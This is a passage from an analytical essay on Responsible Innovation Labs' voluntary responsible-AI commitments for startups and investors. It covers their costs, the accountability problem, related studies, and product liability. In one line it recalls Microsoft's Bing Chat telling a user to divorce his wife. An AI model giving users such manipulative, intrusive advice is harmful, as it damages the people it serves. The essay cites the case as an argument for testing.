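On cost, Bansal answered that RIL had written for companies too small to copy the methods of big ones. In Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023), he said that large companies had plenty of ways to adopt responsible AI but that these were "not practical" for early-stage startups. The protocol is short, which fits this aim, and a company of six can hold a stakeholder forum as an informal conversation. Red teaming and bias tests take longer, and Bansal gave no estimate of the hours or money involved. Adams names one startup that used RIL's resources, Humanitas, which makes AI tools for nonprofits. Its chief executive was due to appear with Bansal to discuss what had worked. This is evidence that a small company can use the material, though RIL naturally chose a satisfied user.

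Labenz, who had been a red teamer for GPT-4, called the commitments "basically just common sense" and thought most of the work was ordinary product discipline. He said any company should ask before a major release whether the product will work for its customers, and that software teams already collect feedback and make improvements. He thought testing was the one item that might be a bigger burden than some companies were used to, but that they needed it. He cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which nine months earlier had told a user to divorce his wife.

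He also wanted companies to scale their testing to the possible harm. The worst a Waymark video script could be was hostile, toxic or racist, so he saw no reason to hold the company to the standards of a leading AI lab. This is sensible, and RIL's loose wording allows it. However, founders and investors may disagree about how much testing is enough, and an investor with little technical knowledge may ask for too much or too little. Bing Chat is also an awkward example for a pledge aimed at startups, since Microsoft had far more people to test its product than any startup does.

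### An illustration with two startups

Two hypothetical companies each have ten employees and an investor that signed the pledge. The first sells a tool that drafts video scripts using another company's model, as Waymark does. The second trains a general-purpose model and publishes it as open source.

| Commitment | Script company | Model publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational buy-in | The staff discuss AI at a regular meeting. | The staff do the same. |
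| Transparency | The company tells customers which model it uses, but depends on its supplier for facts about the training data. | The company publishes a model card, and outsiders can check parts of it by running the model. |
| Forecasting | The likely harms make a short list, with offensive scripts at the top. | The company can estimate what the model is capable of, but cannot list what strangers will do with it. |
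| Auditing and testing | Staff try to provoke bad scripts, and customers approve each script before using it. | Staff can test the version they publish, but not the versions other people will make from it. |
| Improvement | A correction reaches every customer at once. Staff repeat the tests when the supplier changes its model. | The company can publish a better version, but the old copies stay in circulation. |

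The script company might need a few days to set this up and a few hours after each major change. Its main difficulty is that it cannot inspect the supplier's training data, so it has to focus on what its own product does. Labenz's description fits this company well.

The model publisher can easily meet the first two commitments, and publishing its model makes it more transparent than most rivals. Howard's objection applies to the other three, especially testing. The company can honestly promise to test what it releases, including by attempting harmful retraining, and to publish the results, but it cannot guarantee that whatever people build from the model will be safe. If its investor insisted on that guarantee, the company would have to break its word or stop publishing its models, and Howard had warned that closing models would leave defenders worse off.

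## The accountability objection: promises that nobody checks

If a startup signed the commitments and then ignored them, probably nobody outside the company would find out, and the startup would face few consequences if someone did. Safety and human rights advocates often say this about voluntary pledges, but very few seem to have said it about RIL's. Zvi Mowshowitz is the only safety advocate who clearly examined the text, in the same issue of thezvi where he disputed the charge of regulatory capture. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), a study of venture firms and human rights, discusses the pledge briefly. The objection therefore rests mostly on what happened to other voluntary promises.

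### Mowshowitz's reading of the text

Mowshowitz reprinted the commitments and asked whether they were real. In the full text, venture firms promise only to make "reasonable efforts" to carry out their already modest duties. Mowshowitz wrote of the investors' version, "In practice, this does not commit you to much of anything." Limited partners can also sign by saying that they encourage the firms they invest in to sign, which puts them one step further from the startups.

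He thought more highly of the version for companies. Most of it struck him as corporate talk, but he considered the risk assessments, audits and red teaming real duties, and he believed that signatories had also promised to release their test results. The clause actually promises only "appropriate information to internal and/or external audiences", so a startup could keep its word by showing the results to nobody but its own directors.

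Mowshowitz, the pledge's main critic on the safety side, answered "hell no" to whether it was sufficient for a company like OpenAI, Google or Inflection AI. He couldn't see what it would achieve beyond good publicity for companies that don't build the most powerful models, because harming people is usually bad for business anyway. Yet he told such companies to "go for it" until something better came along, since the text was more substantial than most statements of its kind. He also suggested that a company unwilling to write its own policy could promise to follow Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

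### The case against an unenforced pledge

The general argument is that venture firms and founders profit from speed, and a startup that spends a month on testing may lose a customer to one that doesn't. Even sincere signatories can find the promise inconvenient, so outsiders have good reason to ask for proof.

Outsiders can't get that proof from RIL's pledge. Startups are private companies that publish little, and due diligence is confidential, so nobody outside a venture firm can tell whether the firm has ever turned down a startup because of the commitments.

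Signatories also face few consequences for breaking the promise. A profession that regulates itself can usually expel a member, but RIL announced no procedure for removing a signatory. American consumer protection law provides a partial exception because it forbids companies to deceive their customers. A startup that advertised red teaming it had never done could face legal action. It would be much harder to prove that a venture firm had not made reasonable efforts to encourage the companies it funds.

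Critics also fear that voluntary pledges weaken the demand for law, because legislators may think somebody is already dealing with the problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. RIL's effort was partly meant to head off regulation, according to Axios, but there is little evidence that it worked. General Catalyst later asked Congress for a national framework, and few legislators are likely to have dropped a bill because some venture firms had signed a pledge.

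### Silicon Shadows

Human rights due diligence is the ongoing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm its business may do to people's rights. Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, both investors and the companies they fund should do it. Amnesty International USA and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct, tried to find out which AI investors did.

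The researchers chose the ten largest venture firms with at least one investment in generative AI, plus two startup accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator, which give new companies money and training. They read what each firm had published and sent detailed letters on 23 May 2023 and again on 9 November. None of the twelve answered. The researchers then scored each firm out of 16 on its public commitments, formal policies, due diligence and support for portfolio companies. Half of the points were for explicitly mentioning human rights.

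Nine of the twelve firms scored zero, including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Those three had a public commitment to responsible technology, but only Techstars explicitly mentioned human rights in its own. The results were in line with a 2021 survey in which Amnesty found no evidence of any human rights due diligence at 44 of 53 firms.

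Insight and General Catalyst, the two RIL signatories in the study, each got one point for signing. Insight's was awarded under formal policies, and its other seven points came from its own practices, such as hiring an outside adviser to check every new investment for environmental, social and governance risks. General Catalyst got another point for working with RIL on support for its startups. It also got one for due diligence, although according to its scorecard the firm had disclosed nothing about whether it did any on responsible technology. The pledge probably explains that point too, in which case half of General Catalyst's score came from its connection with RIL.

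The study can't show that the pledge failed. Both rounds of letters went out before the launch on 14 November, and the study appeared in December, so it mostly describes earlier practice. If anything, it overrates the two signatories, because it credits them for a promise they had barely had time to act on. It also measures what firms publish, which may differ from what they do. The two organisations therefore went beyond their evidence when they said in the study's press release, Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty*, that leading firms had "refused to implement" basic due diligence.

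One of the zeros is more awkward for RIL because it concerns Bessemer Venture Partners, an investor that had joined RIL. Supporters of RIL's founding charter, which preceded the AI commitments, endorsed innovating intentionally and operating with accountability and transparency. Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* reproduces text from a tax return in which RIL, while still preparing to launch the commitments, named Bessemer among the investors that had joined it. Amnesty's researchers looked for any public statement by Bessemer about responsible technology and found none. This is only one firm, and it may have done more in private.

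Amnesty International asked venture firms for much more than RIL did. It wanted them to publish the results of their due diligence, send high-risk systems to independent auditors, and sell their stakes if a serious problem had no remedy. It also wanted a human rights commitment in the term sheet, the document that sets out the terms of an investment. That commitment would have been a practical addition to RIL's pledge, because founders read term sheets carefully and it would have made responsible conduct a condition of funding.

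Amnesty also called on governments to require human rights due diligence, but even that might not reach RIL's audience. Meredith Veit of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre pointed out that the European Union's planned due diligence law would not cover startups, and that regulators would have to use the AI Act for them.

### How companies kept their promises to the White House

There is better evidence on the promises that large AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red teamers or reported its models' limitations. They applied these to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024. A company got a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in its own public documents by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks and press reports.

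The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One of the 11 was Inflection AI, which also promised to "invest in cybersecurity best practices" when it signed RIL's pledge.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Some of the 16 companies largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. The promises also formally covered only models more powerful than the existing ones. A high score doesn't show that the pledge worked either, because the company might have done the same things without signing. The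 finding most applicable to RIL is that outsiders put a great deal of effort into hundreds of documents and often still couldn't tell whether companies had kept their promises.

Large developers are an imperfect guide to startups. They employ safety researchers and press officers, and reporters follow them closely. The six companies with the highest scores all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. A startup with ten employees publishes far less, so it would probably score lower on the same measure even if it behaved just as well. But a startup's potential investors can demand to see its test results before investing, a check that Google doesn't face. RIL's design could work better than the White House's if investors used that power, although the public would not see the results.

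Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges be precise, suited to the kind of company that signs, and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months later. RIL adapted its text to startups and wrote a separate version for investors, but it didn't make the commitments precise or publicly verifiable. A venture firm could have reported on a single page, without revealing trade secrets, how many of its AI companies had made the commitments and how many had shown it a red-teaming result.

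*VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, a 2026 ImpactAlpha article by Oliver Nixon of the investor network ReframeVenture, reports a survey of 56 venture capital professionals around the world. Nearly three-quarters thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices would do better financially, but only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", and just 27% thought they had enough expertise in-house. The survey didn't separate RIL signatories from other firms. ReframeVenture is a responsible investment community that offers training in the subject, so its respondents may well be more interested in AI risk than the average investor. The 14% figure is more worrying for that reason, and it suggests that many firms couldn't check a startup's promises properly even if they wanted to.

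### Law later, or leadership now

RIL's defenders gave several replies, not all of them consistent with each other. If voluntary commitments are a bridge to regulation, as the Commerce Department official suggested to Axios, it is unfair to judge the pledge as a substitute for law. Companies said they would follow the White House promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. RIL's pledge, as Mowshowitz reprinted it, has no such clause. After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, a startup expecting federal rules to replace the pledge would have had a long wait.

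Bansal's reply applies whoever is president. He told Axios that he hoped for a movement of founders and investors who wanted to lead on responsible AI whether or not regulators acted soon. If no law is coming soon, the choice is between a weak norm and no norm, and the weak one is probably better. This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks the pledge should have waited for legislation, but it doesn't explain why the movement couldn't have published a yearly report on itself.

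Taneja went further and preferred self-regulation for its own sake, at least for the time being. MeriTalk reported that he wanted "radical collaboration" between technology companies and Washington, so that companies could "uphold the spirit of regulation" while officials learned how the technology worked. He thought governments could easily regulate too fast or in the wrong place. He also thought only responsible companies could lead their markets, so they would have a commercial reason to behave well.

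He has a point about speed, because a rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might have fitted the AI agents of 2026 badly. The commercial argument is less convincing when customers can't tell which companies are responsible. Careful and careless startups can display the same pledge, and the careless ones have lower costs. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, a signatory firm, told Axios that wide adoption required comfort and assurance, "where folks are responsible for compliance". The pledge offered comfort, but without some outside check it gave customers little assurance that companies were complying.

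Another reply is that investors and customers do the checking. Bansal and Wagner told Fortune that neither investors nor buyers would want to give money to a startup that couldn't guarantee responsible uses of AI. Lowenstein Sandler expected that signatories might also put pressure on firms that had not signed. Limited partners are probably the most promising source of pressure, because venture firms need their money. Nixon reports that American limited partners have begun to ask direct questions about AI risk, and that about half of the investors in his survey expected the subject to come up in their next fundraising. He also says that large companies are demanding more from their AI suppliers. However, none of this depends on RIL's pledge, and a limited partner that asks only whether a firm has signed will learn very little.

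### Product liability

Nathan Labenz suggested that the pledge could acquire legal force without a new statute. On The Cognitive Revolution, he read out a summary of American product liability law from Perplexity, an AI search engine. According to the summary, everyone who helps make or distribute a product can be liable for the damage it causes, and a manufacturer must meet a standard of care, which is the care that is reasonable for experts in making similar products. Labenz reasoned that if experts came to accept norms like RIL's, an injured customer could cite them as evidence of what a careful company does. A startup that had never signed might then have to explain why it hadn't tested its product.

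He wondered whether critics were hostile to the pledge partly because they wanted to stop such norms from gaining recognition. He also argued that anyone who believed AI was harmless should have no objection to ordinary product liability.

The argument is sound but limited. In negligence cases, American courts consider what other companies in the industry do, and published standards can be part of the evidence. But courts don't treat custom as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most of the trade didn't carry them either. So a court could require more than RIL's list, and a company that followed every item could still lose. Many American product cases also don't depend on whether the company took care. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, and the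 maker's good intentions are no defence.

RIL's wording also limits the commitments' usefulness in court. The forecasting commitment promises "reasonable steps to identify the foreseeable risks", which is close to what negligence law already requires. Specific items, such as red teaming and written test results, would be more useful to a lawyer. A startup that documented a danger and released the product anyway could have created evidence against itself. That risk might lead some companies to fix the danger and others to keep fewer records.

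A court is also unlikely to give a norm much weight unless it is recognized, and RIL's doesn't seem to have become the usual reference even among investors. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) announced a "pioneering" due diligence toolkit, developed with ReframeVenture and ImpactVC, and didn't mention RIL. Paul Fehlinger of the institute said that investors "urgently need guidance", two years after RIL published a protocol meant to provide some.

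Even if a lawsuit succeeded, the startup would usually owe the damages. A small company may have too little money to pay for a serious injury, and its investors normally lose no more than they invested. The legal risk Labenz points to therefore gives founders a reason to test their products, but it does little to hold the venture firms to their own promise.

### RIL since the launch

After the launch, the number of signatories grew to more than 100, including more than 50 venture firms, according to tax-return text reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at Responsible Innovation Labs*. RIL said that the pledge had also led to a continuing group in which venture investors learned from one another, and that it had brought together limited partners who managed more than $500 billion. RIL admitted that it needed better ways to measure its impact than counting attendees, signatories and the money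 they managed, which is close to what a critic would have said.

RIL doesn't appear to have published a compliance report or a revised version of the commitments since then. Its newsletter's resource list, *Resources*, includes an April 2024 guide to election risks for startups, lessons from the presidential election published that December, and a June 2025 essay called "Growth, for Good." Around the 2024 election, Bansal largely blamed complex regulations and changing politics for startups falling short on responsible innovation in practice, according to Literal Humans' *US Election Special with Gaurab Bansal, Executive Director of Responsible Innovation Labs*. People who wanted outside checks would have explained the shortfall differently.

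RIL's budget would have limited any attempt at enforcement. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* show that revenue rose from about $980,000 in 2023 to $2.49 million in 2024, when all of it came from contributions. RIL spent about $540,000 on pay that year. A staff on that payroll couldn't have audited the more than 100 signatories and the startups they fund, but it could have sent them a questionnaire and published the answers.

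By 2025 RIL was working more directly with founders. The Startups & Society Initiative, which also promotes responsible technology, described RIL's coaching, a September summit called EDGES, and plans for a consortium of startups. The mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc* is about helping startups "drive competitive advantage while advancing human flourishing", and doesn't mention AI. Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) summarises a February 2026 speech in which Taneja still argued for responsible innovation. RIL's own work that year is harder to trace, but it had funding from a $500,000 Ford Foundation grant for general support, which runs until December 2026.
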